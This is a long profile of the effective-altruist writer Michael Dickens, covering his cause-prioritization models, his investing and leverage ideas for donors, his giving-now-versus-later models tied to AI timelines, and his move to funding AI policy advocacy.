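# Michael Dickens: Effective Altruist Writer, Donor and Advocate of an AI Pause

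## Who is Michael Dickens, and how did they choose causes before turning to AI?

Michael Dickens is an independent researcher and blogger who writes about how to do the most good with money. They used to work as a software developer at Affirm, an American lending company. They write the blog Philosophical Multicore and cross-post much of it to the Effective Altruism Forum. They keep their giving money in a donor-advised fund, a US charitable account that lets donors take the tax deduction when they contribute and recommend grants later. Since 2024 they have mainly funded and argued for AI policy advocacy, above all a pause on frontier AI. For about a decade before that, they worked on the more general question of how a donor should compare causes that have almost nothing in common.

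That question is central to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others most. Its members use the term cause prioritization for comparing whole problem areas, such as poverty, animal welfare and AI risk, to decide where money or work does the most good. Many of them, including Dickens, accept some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. Longtermists tend to worry about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's value. One such risk is a misaligned AI, which pursues aims other than those its makers intend. Making an AI pursue the intended aims is called alignment.

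Dickens came to effective altruism in the early 2010s, when the movement's name was still new. *ESP Biography*, a page from Stanford's ESP teaching programme, lists a Michael Dickens of the class of 2016 who taught "Doing Good in the 21st Century" in April 2014. Given the name and subject, this is very likely the same person. The course description used the term "high-impact altruism" rather than "effective altruism".

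Stanford had a student EA group at the time. It began with ties to THINK (The High Impact Network), which launched in August 2012, according to the EA Forum's *THINK* entry. Richard (2015) recounts in *Stanford EA History and Lessons Learned* that the group needed more than two years to win university approval and never drew more than four people to a meeting in its first year. By mid-2015, 20 to 25 people were coming to its twice-weekly meetings. Dickens gave feedback on Alex Richard's history and posted it to the Forum, so they were close to the group, but Richard does not mention them holding any office in it.

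Dickens once wrote in a Forum profile that investing strategy had lately been their main subject, but the only job in that profile is the one at Affirm. Dickens is sometimes described as an investing analyst, which goes further than this evidence supports. The blog was running by September 2015 and had its present name by April 2016. That month, in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, Dickens (2016) argued that even a large foundation should concentrate on the few causes it thinks most effective.

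### Premises and criteria

The fullest account of Dickens's early thinking is *My Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2015), an essay from September 2015. Dickens spent about 100 hours comparing causes and charities, which changed their mind about where to give. They did this partly because Buck Shlegeris, a fellow effective altruist, had complained that the movement spent only a tenth as much time discussing cause prioritization as it should.

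Dickens starts from hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. They value their own enjoyable experiences, and therefore think it reasonable to value enjoyable experiences in general. They conclude that pleasure and pain count wherever they occur, including in animals, simulated minds and artificial organisms. Dickens thought the evidence showed that chickens, pigs and probably fish feel pain, and considered insects less likely to. They give future beings the same moral status as present ones, so they think a donor may discount future beings for the chance that they never exist, but not because they live later. In their view, the best possible outcome would be a universe full of beings with as much joy as possible, though Dickens was unsure whether two identical experiences are worth more than one.

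They did not claim to be certain about any of this. But they said they could not see what it would mean for the theory to be false, and that arguments from strange thought experiments did not persuade them.

If future beings count equally and there could be vastly more of them than there are people alive now, almost all the value at stake lies in the far future. Dickens did not always act on this. They first gave to the top charities of GiveWell, which evaluates mainly global poverty programmes, and later to animal charities, because the evidence there was clearer. Conversations with Shlegeris, Carl Shulman and Pablo Stafforini shifted them towards far-future causes, but an objection from Jeff Kaufman, another effective altruist, still worried them. Kaufman argued that people succeed when they get feedback, and that someone working on AI risk could be entirely wrong about which theorems matter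 and never find out. Dickens accepted much of this, so they decided to support far-future work only where the organization gave indirect signs of competence, such as meeting its short-term goals.

Dickens judged each option on five criteria: size of impact, strength of evidence, tractability, neglectedness and learning value. Neglectedness means how little money or work a problem receives relative to its importance, and they paired it with a charity's room for more funding. The usual EA list has only importance, tractability and neglectedness. Adding strength of evidence and learning value affects the result, since the first counts against AI research and the second counts in favour of small research charities.

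### Three finalists and a fundraiser for poker players

Dickens ruled out several strong candidates because they had little room for more funding. Staff at two existential risk centres, one in Cambridge and one in Oxford, said money was not their main constraint. The Future of Life Institute had $10 million from Elon Musk, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, had added about $1.2 million to cover the remaining good proposals. Dickens reasoned that if Open Philanthropy had already decided how much the institute should have in total, it would give one dollar less for every dollar a small donor gave. Shulman replied in the comments that Open Philanthropy would spread the money it saved across its other grants.

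Three finalists remained. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mathematical research on AI alignment, had the strongest claim to an enormous impact, but the evidence was rather weak because few outsiders cited its papers and few respected AI researchers endorsed it. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for poverty, had the highest learning value and a budget of only about $150,000 a year. Raising for Effective Giving (REG) persuaded professional poker players to donate to charities, including the other two finalists.

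Dickens chose REG based on a calculation. REG had raised about $617,000 over four quarters, and Dickens estimated that it had spent $100,000. They then weighted each dollar raised by a guess at how much good it did compared with a dollar given to the best charity, once assuming that AI safety mattered most and once assuming that animals did.

| Where the money went | Raised ($ thousands) | Weight if AI matters most | Weight if animals matter most |
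|---|---|---|---|
| GBS Switzerland, REG's parent body | 178 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ACE | 25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Vegetarian advocacy | 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Speculative animal groups | 45 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| MIRI | 53 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Other, mostly GiveWell charities | 216 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The weighted totals come to about $156,000 in MIRI-equivalent money and $145,000 in ACE-equivalent money, or roughly $1.50 for every dollar REG spent. Dickens could not decide whether AI or animals mattered more, but by these estimates, giving to REG did more for either cause than a direct gift.

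Without the money that went to REG's parent body, the ratios fall to about 1.2 and 1.1, so the argument holds only narrowly. Dickens deliberately kept the weights within a factor of ten of each other because they distrusted any argument that made one charity a thousand times better than the rest. A donor who trusted such an argument for MIRI or ACE should have given to that charity directly, because REG had raised less for either one than it had spent. Dickens planned to give their entire 2015 donation budget to REG, and in 2016 they confirmed that they had donated to it.

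In the essay, Dickens also worried that an AI that faithfully adopted current human values might care little about animals and could fill the universe with wild-animal suffering. Few people working on alignment shared this worry. Dickens thought this outcome less likely than not, but counted the risk against the Future of Life Institute, which funded some research on inferring human values. It also affected Dickens's view of MIRI, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, did not think animals morally relevant at all. Its new director, Nate Soares, did, and agreed that copying present human values into an AI would be a bad idea. Dickens suspected that research on cooperation between agents might be safer for animals than research on encoding what people want. Dickens was still writing about the subject in November 2026, arguing on Philosophical Multicore that a superintelligence (AI far more capable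 than people at nearly all mental work) that was bad for animals would probably be bad for humans too.

Shulman mainly criticized the premises, arguing that the far future dominates everything else if one simply adds up welfare, but much less so if one gives weight to other moral views, such as special obligations to people with whom one has a relationship. Dickens found those views very implausible and made no allowance for them, but conceded that Shulman understood utilitarianism better and believed it less firmly, which was a reason for less confidence. Another commenter doubted that MIRI's staff could do groundbreaking mathematics. Dickens replied that AI safety was so new that it did not need geniuses. The commenter answered that MIRI worked in decision theory and logic, which were not new, and had the stronger argument on that narrower point.

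### Correcting estimates with a prior

Dickens chose the weights in the 2015 calculation by intuition, but soon came to think this was inadequate. They had discounted animal charities for weak evidence by a factor they could not justify. The following spring, they wrote a series on how to do such calculations properly. In *On Priors*, Dickens (2016) explained that effective altruists often disagree about causes because they disagree about how much evidence to demand, and that a formal model can put that disagreement into numbers.

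The model uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how effective a given kind of charitable programme tends to be, set before looking at any particular programme. A cost-effectiveness estimate for a programme then shifts that belief, and a more robust estimate shifts it further. *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2016) uses log-normal distributions for both the prior and the estimate, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits quantities where an error is as likely to double the answer as to halve it. The model measures effectiveness in units of the direct benefit of a donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households.

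For example, suppose someone claims that a programme is 1,000 times as good as GiveDirectly, the prior centres on 1, and the prior and estimate have equal variance. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the claim is 3 and the prior is 0. The revised belief is an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, so here it is 1.5, or about 32 times as good as GiveDirectly. (Strictly, 32 is the median of the revised distribution. The mean is higher because log-normal distributions have long upper tails.) If the estimate has four times the variance of the prior, the same claim shrinks to about 4 times. Dickens did this calculation for campaigns to get hens out of cages, and with equal variances, a raw estimate of 22,000 times GiveDirectly fell to 148 times.

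The full model also covered far-future effects, with 80% credence intervals for dozens of inputs, and several of its results surprised Dickens. Even for GiveDirectly, the estimated far-future effects were about 1,000 times larger than the direct ones. Animal advocacy came out about twice as good as AI safety research, mostly because it might make a future civilization kinder to all sentient beings. The raw estimate for AI safety was about a hundred times higher, but it was also far less certain, so the prior reduced it more.

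At first, a third option, persuading AI researchers to care about animals, beat both by a factor of ten or more. In June 2016, Dickens found that a simple arithmetic error had inflated its raw estimate by several orders of magnitude. With the error fixed, this option came out slightly worse than AI safety research.

The absolute numbers in the remaining results deserve very little weight. With Dickens's preferred priors, animal advocacy scored 20,000 and AI safety 10,000. With every prior set to 1, the scores fell about eightyfold, to 240 and 119, though the order stayed the same. The comparison of cage-free campaigns with the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on guesses about the far future. Dickens had valued a day of a caged hen's suffering at a third of a human's. At one hundredth, the campaigns still came out about seven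 times better than bed nets. The nets edged ahead only when the value fell to around one ten-thousandth.

Critics questioned both the model's inputs and its method. Shulman pointed out that, by Dickens's figures, matter arranged purely to produce happiness would do so less efficiently than insects, which is a contradiction. He also noted that the model left out futures in which biological life exists alongside far larger numbers of machine minds. Dickens called the happiness figure "pretty clearly a mistake" and agreed to most of the changes, but thought nobody should be much more than 90% sure what a civilization a thousand years from now will be made of. Another reader argued that even a small yearly chance of extinction adds up over cosmic time and should reduce the value of the future. Dickens answered that the yearly risk would fall once life had spread to other planets, and that a tenfold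 change in such a large number would barely affect the result once the prior was applied.

Shulman's objection to the prior itself is harder to answer. Using a fixed log-normal curve means making strong assumptions about how rare extremely good opportunities are, and nobody has the data to support them. Dickens had acknowledged in the post that the next most plausible curve, a Pareto distribution, would make promising but poorly evidenced work look much better. AI safety was that kind of work, so it may have ranked below animal advocacy partly because of the choice of curve. Dickens's general defence was that donors who refuse to model still have to choose, and then rely on an intuition that has the same gaps and that others can't inspect.

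### Population ethics and unawareness in 2026

Dickens still works this way. They spent about 200 hours deciding where to donate in 2025, twice as long as they spent on the 2015 essay. In 2026 they also went back to the moral premises, starting with population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

In *Population ethics is a big deal*, Dickens (2026) released a quiz of 13 to 17 questions that shows people which of their answers contradict one another and which commit them to conclusions most people dislike. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, wrote the first draft, and Dickens checked and largely rewrote the text. The central questions follow an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which starts with a world of very happy people. The first step makes them slightly happier and adds a separate group whose lives are good but less so. The second step makes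 everyone equally well off and raises total welfare. Many people judge each step an improvement. But repeating the steps often enough produces a vast population with lives barely worth living, and if every step is an improvement, this world must be better than the original one. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the steps, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

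Dickens argues that donors cannot avoid such puzzles. Bed nets raise the population, at least at first, by saving children, while family planning lowers it. Charity evaluators usually count the years of life that nets save and ignore the lives that family planning prevents, and it is difficult to justify doing both.

In the comments, the philosopher Michael Plant objected that the quiz treats people as certain of one theory. Plant leans towards the view that only people who will exist anyway count, but gives some credence to other views, and so judged that adding a miserable person makes a world worse. The quiz classed this answer under a theory Plant does not hold. Dickens admitted that they had not thought of moral uncertainty, and said that allowing for it would create too many possible answers for a short quiz. Another reader asked for a question on whether enough barely happy lives can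 outweigh terrible suffering, and Dickens added one to a second version. According to Philosophical Multicore, 582 people had taken the first version by mid-September.

In 2015 Dickens dismissed the strange implications of utilitarianism. The quiz gives that attitude better support, because if every consistent view of population has some implication that most people dislike, having one cannot by itself refute a theory. But the quiz does not show which theory is true. In October 2026 Dickens offered a positive case, the "convergence argument", for the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it. The argument supposes that there is a true moral theory and that careful reflection tends to move people towards it. If so, the view that people reach after long reflection has some evidence in its favour. Some philosophers have reached the total view. Huemer (2008),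 in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the repugnant conclusion and attributes the contrary intuition to several distorting influences. However, the argument faces a selection problem, since the people who spend years on population ethics may have leaned towards the total view before they began.

In a series of essays on "the challenge of unawareness", Anthony DiGiovanni has since raised a stronger form of Kaufman's worry about feedback, arguing that we have not even thought of many of the consequences our actions will have. The 2016 model could represent ignorance as a wide range around an estimate and still produce a best guess, but nobody can put a range around a possibility they have never thought of. The challenge therefore threatens every far-future comparison Dickens has made, including those that favour work on AI. In August 2026 Dickens entered a reply in an essay competition on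 the subject. They still defended acting on one's best guess, and rated their conclusion "likely".

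## How does Dickens think altruists should invest, and when should they give?

Dickens has to decide how to invest their donor-advised fund and how quickly to give the money away. As they explain in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026), they put much of what they earned at a tech startup into the fund. They now earn very little, so it may hold most of what they will ever donate.

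### Why a donor is not an ordinary investor

A donor's investment losses matter less than those of someone saving for retirement, because other donors fund the same cause, while a person who loses half their retirement savings has to live on half as much. In *How Much Leverage Should Altruists Use* (2020), Dickens imagines a donor who can add $1 million to a cause that already has $1 billion, where each doubling of the cause's money does the same amount of good. Because $1 million is so small next to $1 billion, the donor's second million would do almost exactly as much good as the first. The donor should therefore prefer a coin toss for $2 million or nothing to any guaranteed sum below about $999,500. Dickens guesses that most people spending the money on themselves would accept $50,000 to $300,000 instead of the coin toss.

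This suggests that small donors can almost ignore risk, but only if their returns are independent of other donors' returns. Usually they aren't, because most donors own much the same shares and so lose money together, just when charities are short of it. Dickens takes this point from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and concludes that many small donors with the same investments should be about as cautious as one large donor.

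The combined portfolio of everyone who funds the cause is therefore what matters. In *Asset Allocation and Leverage for Altruists with Constraints*, also from 2020, Dickens argues that donors should invest to move the shared pool towards the ideal portfolio, rather than hold that portfolio themselves. If the ideal is half asset A and half asset B, and everyone else owns only A, a small donor should buy only B. If two donors have the same values but one buys US shares while the other bets against them, one of them is making a mistake, and Dickens thinks they should talk and agree on a plan.

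### How much to borrow

Investors use leverage when they borrow to invest more than they own, which enlarges both gains and losses. Dickens works from a standard rule for how much leverage to use:

leverage = (expected return − safe interest rate) ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much returns swing from year to year. Risk aversion describes how quickly extra money loses its value. At 0, each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, while at 1, each doubling of money is worth the same. Most individuals fall between 1 and 4. Dickens puts research on existential risk at about 1, because some evidence suggests that research progress grows with the logarithm of spending. He puts cash transfers to poor people near 0, because so many people are about equally poor that the millionth recipient benefits nearly as much as the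 first.

For example, a globally diversified portfolio might have an expected return of 4.5% after inflation and a standard deviation of 12%. In 2020 the safe rate after inflation was about zero. With a risk aversion of 1, the rule gives 0.045 ÷ 0.0144, or about 3.1 dollars invested for each dollar owned. Dickens's figure is 3.4 because they treat returns as log-normal, which changes both inputs slightly. The last column below halves their figures, since doubling risk aversion halves the amount to invest.

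| Portfolio | Expected real return | Standard deviation | Leverage at risk aversion 1 | Leverage at risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global index, low volatility | 1.6% | 4% | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Global index, high volatility | 4.5% | 12% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Value, momentum and trend fund | 9% | 13% | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Managed futures | 4% | 11% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Last two combined | 7% | 10% | 7.8 | 3.9 |

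Dickens did not recommend borrowing this much. The rule assumes that future returns are known, but they are uncertain. Dickens used a forecast that large US companies would return 0.4% a year after inflation, with a 95% interval from −3.4% to 4.1%. Under the rule, a donor would put about a fifth of their money in US shares at the central figure, bet against them at the bottom of the interval, and borrow about as much as they own to invest in them at the top.

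Using too much leverage also does more harm than using too little. With a risk aversion of 1, an investor who uses half the ideal leverage keeps three quarters of the long-run gain over cash. An investor who uses twice the ideal leverage keeps none of it, and anyone who goes further falls behind cash. This is a good reason to aim low, and Dickens suggests halving the leverage as a rough correction. Crashes also happen more often than a log-normal curve implies, and investors pay more than the safe rate to borrow. One extra percentage point of interest would cut the simple answer above from 3.1 to 2.4.

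Some of the inputs were weak. Dickens got the 9% return for the value, momentum and trend fund by subtracting 8.5 percentage points from the return in a historical simulation, and noted that a more cautious discount would leave 5.9%. That change alone would lower the leverage from 6.1 to about 3.8. In a comment under the essay, they said they had "kind of made up" the managed futures return, though the historical record they cited was much better than their guess.

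However, Dickens thought most altruists took too little risk, and that funders had a reason to borrow to invest now if their cause was likely to attract more donors later. If a cause's only funder has $10 million and expects others to bring $20 million in today's money, the market affects only a third of the cause's eventual funds. Dickens would have the funder triple the risk on the $10 million. They thought the right leverage for altruists was likely 2:1 to 3:1, and perhaps much higher in theory, but said they would probably use less than their own calculations implied. Many donors could not follow this advice because they invest through donor-advised funds, which typically offer only a small set of investments.

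Many investors also dislike that the rule penalizes unusually good returns as well as unusually bad ones, since both raise variance. Dickens defended this in "Upside Volatility Is Bad", a November 2025 post on Philosophical Multicore. For a given average return, the penalty follows from the diminishing value of money. Suppose one investment always gains 10%, while another has a 90% chance of gaining nothing and a 10% chance of doubling. Both average 10%, and neither loses money. But to someone with a risk aversion of 1, the second is worth only as much as a guaranteed 7.2% gain, because each extra dollar from the doubling matters less than the one before.

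### Investments that other donors do not hold

If the main problem is that donors lose money at the same time, an investment that moves independently of their portfolios is valuable even when its return is modest. Dickens estimated the benefit in *Uncorrelated Investments for Altruists* (2020). He assumes that all donors hold a stock and bond portfolio with ideal leverage, and that before borrowing it returns 3% a year with a standard deviation of 12%. If one small donor switches to an asset with the same standard deviation, a 1% return and no correlation with the other donors' portfolios, the switch is worth as much as a guaranteed extra 0.7% a year, or $7,000 on $1 million. If the asset returns 3%, the benefit rises to 5.9% a year.

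An asset with a lower return can be the better choice because everyone in the example has already borrowed the ideal amount, so another dollar in the standard portfolio earns just enough to offset the risk it adds. A dollar in the independent asset adds hardly any risk to the pool, and nearly all its return is a gain. Dickens warned that the example was illustrative, and it assumes that the donor can find such an asset.

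Commodities were one candidate. Over about 150 years they had returned more than the safe rate, with a correlation of only 0.23 to stocks and essentially none to bonds. Another was to buy shares in emerging markets while betting against US shares. In October 2020, one investment firm's ten-year forecast put annual returns after inflation at 6.9% for emerging markets and 0.2% for the United States, so Dickens expected 4% to 5% from the combination after costs. His estimate depends heavily on that forecast, and he noted that such a trade should normally return zero on average.

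Dickens preferred factor investing, which means choosing assets by traits that have predicted returns in the past. Value investors buy shares that are cheap relative to measures such as earnings. Momentum investors buy assets that have risen more than others over the past 6 to 12 months, and trend followers buy whatever has risen at all. Dickens cited a replication of 447 claimed market patterns, in which most failed but value and momentum held up. Value had done badly since about 2007, but Dickens relied on researchers who thought cheap companies had simply become cheaper and would recover. No one can tell from a few years of poor results whether a strategy is out of favour or has stopped working.

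They argued that competition had not removed these gains partly because a factor investor may trail the market for many years, which most people cannot bear. Dickens expected this to put off most altruists too. Much of the advice would also suit an ordinary investor, since anyone would like a good return that does not depend on the stock market. The altruistic argument adds most for assets that an ordinary investor would hold only in moderation, because a small donor can hold nothing else and rely on other donors' investments to diversify the overall pool.

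### Should AI safety donors own AI shares?

A donor can also look for assets that pay off when money is most useful to the cause, which Dickens calls mission-correlated investing. One form is mission hedging, an idea from the economist Brigitte Roth Tran. *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* extends it to investors in general. For example, a climate foundation might buy oil shares so that it has more money if the world burns more oil and the problem grows. If oil declines, the foundation loses money, but it also needs less.

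In 2020 Dickens ranked mission hedging well below getting a good return for the risk and having low correlation with other donors, though they had not yet studied it. They returned to the subject in a series of essays in 2021 and 2022, the first of which pointed out that hedgers want to track quantities, not prices. For example, oil can become more expensive when producers pump less of it, so a hedge on the price would pay out as the problem shrinks. Dickens published a preliminary model of mission-correlated investing in April 2022, and that August they concluded that philanthropists probably should not mission-hedge AI progress.

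The case for hedging is that AI shares would probably do well if AI advanced quickly, when safety work might be most urgent. Dickens's own argument about the shared pool weighs against it. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (November 2026), Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that several of the largest AI safety funders were already heavily exposed to AI. If so, a small donor who buys AI shares adds to the pool's existing exposure. In support of hedging, one of the people Chen consulted said that a crash might not matter much because safety funding would be worth far less if AI stalled. The choice depends on how much less it would be worth, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

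### Giving now or later

Waiting to give is better if a donor's investments grow faster than a dollar loses its power to do good. Philanthropists call the yearly rate of that loss the discount rate. With a 5% return, a donor should wait if a dollar given next year does 3% less good than one given today, but give now if it does 8% less good. For existential risk, the discount rate includes the chance that a catastrophe happens before the donor spends the money. Dickens wrote about how to reverse-engineer the discount rate in July 2021. Later that month, they used questions on the forecasting site Metaculus to suggest that money would do more good in the future.

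Their earlier models had been inconclusive. In *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens, 2020), giving later looked better in the simplest case, where the movement does not grow and nobody else spends on the problem. Growth in the movement or in outside spending favoured giving now. If donations reduced the risk only for a time, the best plan was to spend a share of the budget in each period. To make the problem solvable, Dickens had reduced some of these models to a choice between giving now and giving a century from now, so they are little help in deciding how much to give this year.

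Dickens says they spent about 200 hours on the problem in 2020, put it aside for a year and then wrote a working program in an hour. The result, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021), treats all AI safety donors as one fund that decides once a decade how much to spend on research. In the model, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, arrives at an unknown date. If the fund has paid for enough research by then, humanity survives and benefits from whatever money is left; otherwise, everyone dies. Spending early protects against an early arrival, while waiting lets the investments grow and pay for more research later.

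If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050, as surveys at the time suggested, spending under the model's best plan peaked at about 3% of the fund a year. If the median estimate for AGI was ten years away, the best plan was to spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% afterwards. If it was 100 years away, the best plan was to spend nothing for the first 50 years and then about 1% a year. Dickens concluded that shorter timelines probably do mean faster spending, but said that the model was wrong in its details. For example, it assumed that money could turn into research instantly and at any scale.

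A reader, William Kiely, objected to the value the model gave to leftover money. He argued that if a friendly AGI could prevent all later catastrophes, the size of the fund would hardly matter compared with whether humanity survived, so donors should simply maximize the chance of survival. An earlier draft of the model had worked that way and spent a much larger share of the fund each decade, sometimes all of it at once. Dickens changed it because a fund with nothing else to buy will obviously spend heavily on safety, and wanted to see whether shorter timelines still mattered when the fund had another use for its money. That supports the general conclusion, but it means the low spending rates depend on a premise Dickens did not claim was more accurate.

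### The 2026 model

In May 2026 Dickens considered how much of their own fund to give each year. They assumed their money would stop mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. The effects of early donations can compound, while later donations benefit from better information. Since Dickens did not know which advantage was greater, they decided that if they knew the date of the singularity, they would give the same amount every year until then.

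Altruists don't know when the singularity will come, so they divide their money according to how likely each date is. Suppose it is equally likely to come in 5 years or in 10. Dickens sets aside half the money for each possibility, spending the first half at 20% a year for five years and the second at 10% a year for ten. Total spending is then 15% of the starting wealth a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. If the singularity comes after five years, a quarter of the money remains unspent because it was reserved for the longer timeline.

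The full model does the same with a continuous range of dates. It multiplies the probability of each date by the yearly donation that would suit it, then adds up the results for all the dates still to come to get the donation for a given year. Dickens tried two probability distributions with a median of seven years: a log-normal, and a Pareto, which gives more weight to very long timelines and which he adjusted to rule out a singularity in the first three years. Both gave a first donation of around 20% of the starting wealth, with smaller amounts later. Someone certain of a seven-year timeline would give about 14% a year. Uncertainty raises the first donation because a short timeline increases the ideal rate by more than an equally likely long one lowers it.

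Dickens advised recalculating before each donation, since each year without a singularity changes the odds. They also noted that the model does not directly compare the benefits of early and late giving, leaves out investment returns, uses a single curve for the timeline, and treats the singularity as sudden when the change might be gradual. In the comments, Peter McCluskey said their own giving was also influenced by the expectation that other people will donate more as they grow richer and more aware of AI. In Dickens's 2020 models, growth in other people's spending was a reason to give sooner.

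Another commenter, OscarD, thought that leaving out investment returns was a serious gap. Dickens usually assumes 5% a year after inflation, which turns $1 into about $1.40 over seven years and would only slightly change the results. OscarD thought it reasonable to expect 50% to 100% a year from hedge funds that bet on AI, given their record. At 50%, $1 becomes about $17 in seven years, which would make the case for waiting much stronger.

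Dickens answered that OscarD should either extrapolate from history, using the long-run market return of about 5%, or explain why other people, who can see the same record, have not already bid up the price of the shares expected to do better. Dickens cited research by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French on reversals, in which shares that do very well for three to five years tend to do worse than the market afterwards. Successful mutual funds also tend to fall back to average. Dickens added that AI shares might still be a good investment.

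This answers the argument from past performance, but OscarD had also given a reason of the kind Dickens asked for. OscarD suggested that AI, robotics, chips and their suppliers make up perhaps 3% of the world's capital and could make up most of it after an intelligence explosion, so their owners might gain thirtyfold in about a decade. That would be only about 40% a year, though OscarD thought more selective bets could beat it. The estimate also assumes that the explosion happens and that today's shareholders capture the growth. If AI companies raise much of their capital by selling new shares, much of the gain will go to the buyers. The argument supports expecting more than 5% a year, but not 50% to 100%.

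Dickens returned to the subject in October 2026 in "How I'm thinking about giving now vs. later for AI safety" on Philosophical Multicore, and wrote that they had been trying for eight years to come up with a good model. Between 2021 and May 2026, their modelled rate for the early years had risen from at most 5% a year to about 20%. Shorter timelines explain only part of the rise, because the 2021 model gave just 5% even with a median timeline of ten years. Dickens also no longer counted on having any use for the money after AI transforms the world, a view close to the one Kiely had urged on them five years earlier.

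## Why did Dickens begin funding AI policy, and where has the money gone?

Dickens worried about existential risk for more than a decade before giving any money directly to reduce it. The 2015 gift to REG helped MIRI only indirectly. Later donations went to groups such as the Sentience Institute, which studies how moral concern might extend to more kinds of beings, and then to the Global Priorities Institute, which researched how to compare causes. Dickens says they supported the Global Priorities Institute partly to avoid thinking about that question themselves. That changed in November 2024, when *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024) set out a plan to give $40,000 to groups working on AI policy.

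Dickens had accepted most of the arguments for funding AI policy years earlier, and blamed the delay on emotional distaste. They were 90% confident that animal welfare today matters far more in total than human welfare, so putting anything else first felt irresponsible. They disliked hearing people talk about "human extinction" as if no other beings would be affected, and they distrusted the judgement of people who ignored animals. In 2024 they decided that these feelings had been overriding their conclusions. Their estimate of the danger from AI had barely risen, but the threat had come to feel more real.

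### From animals to AI policy

Dickens attached a credence, meaning a degree of confidence, to most steps of the argument.

| Judgement | Credence |
|---|---|
| With equal funding, work on existential risk does more good than longtermist work for animals | 75% |
| It still does more good at current funding levels | 65% |
| Existential risk is a higher priority than global priorities research | 70% |
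| AI policy is more promising than technical alignment research | 80% |
| Going from no regulation to mediocre regulation matters more than going from mediocre to good | 70% |
| Policy advocacy is more neglected than policy research | 90% |

Dickens based the first judgement on the idea that animals would probably be fine if people built a friendly AI. Dickens thought global priorities research might have to settle some deep questions in ethics before people could fully align an AI, but that a misaligned AI could kill everyone first. Dickens believed researchers had almost no chance of answering those questions in time, however much money they had, while a mostly friendly AI might leave room to work out the rest later. Dickens was 95% confident that engineered pandemics are much less likely than AI to cause extinction, and 85% confident that nuclear war is less of an extinction risk.

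If the second, third and fourth judgements in the table are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 36%, so a reasonable person could easily choose differently. That doesn't make AI policy a bad choice, since a donor has to pick something.

Dickens had never thought alignment research was on pace to succeed before very advanced AI arrived. They had hoped the field would grow fast enough as the dangers became obvious, but by 2024 they had given up that hope. Policy looked more promising than they had expected. SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, had won wide support before the governor vetoed it. In one poll, 56% of voters said slowing AI progress significantly would be good, and 27% disagreed. Dickens had previously deferred to people with better social skills, who expected the public to recoil from talk of extinction. The polls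 suggested those people were wrong, so Dickens began to trust their own judgement of policy groups.

### A model of research against policy

Dickens compared policy with technical research in a rough model that treats a donation like a vote. Just as a vote matters only if it breaks a tie, a donation to alignment research matters in the model only if it brings total spending up to the amount needed to solve alignment. Dickens's median guesses were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. Dickens was very unsure of both numbers and used distributions with much fatter tails than normal distributions, so the two ranges overlap heavily. With normal distributions, a donation would have almost no chance of changing the outcome.

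In a simplified version, the result depends heavily on this uncertainty. If both amounts are log-normal with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, spending has about an 8% chance of reaching the required amount, and a gift that raises total spending by 0.1% has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of making the difference. With the same medians but a standard deviation of a factor of about three, these chances fall to about 0.2% and 1 in 220,000.

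With Dickens's own inputs, policy came out about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. The result reverses if someone puts the chance of solving alignment without government intervention close to 50%, because extra research money is then most likely to determine whether alignment is solved. In the simplified version, raising that chance from 8% to 50% makes a gift to research about 2.7 times as valuable, which nearly cancels a threefold advantage for policy.

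Dickens said they had chosen policy before building the model, and called its numbers made up. If the model had given a different answer, Dickens would have changed the model first, and changed their mind only if no reasonable inputs produced the answer they expected. The model therefore shows that Dickens's beliefs are consistent with each other, but it is not independent evidence that policy is better.

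Dickens also preferred policy advocacy (persuading the public or lawmakers to adopt rules) to policy research (working out what the rules should be). They admitted having little argument for this. Their best reasons were the last two judgements in the table and a suspicion, held with 50% confidence, that writing a law to slow AI would not be hard.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected in the comments that campaigning against AI companies might do more harm than good. He thought the outcome could depend on how much effort the companies put into alignment during a short period of very fast progress, and their executives might make less effort if they associated safety with political enemies. He preferred to prepare for a later campaign, when the danger would be more obvious. He also noted that Dickens had listed only cases where working inside an institution had failed,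 although abolition in the United States had depended on people such as Abraham Lincoln gaining power within a government that enforced slavery.

Dickens replied that the comment had made them less certain, but they thought the argument held only if alignment was fairly easy, progress was gradual and company leaders were open to persuasion. They did not expect protests for a pause to work either, and were choosing the plan that looked least bad.

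### Reviewing 28 organizations

Dickens first looked for an expert grantmaker to defer to, but most focused on technical research. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had current recommendations on AI policy, but Dickens found them late, and three of its seven picks were the three groups Dickens liked least. So Dickens reviewed 28 organizations alone, spending an hour or two on each and stopping at the first good reason not to donate. Dickens warned that they could be badly wrong about many of the organizations and that they had friends at two, METR and Palisade.

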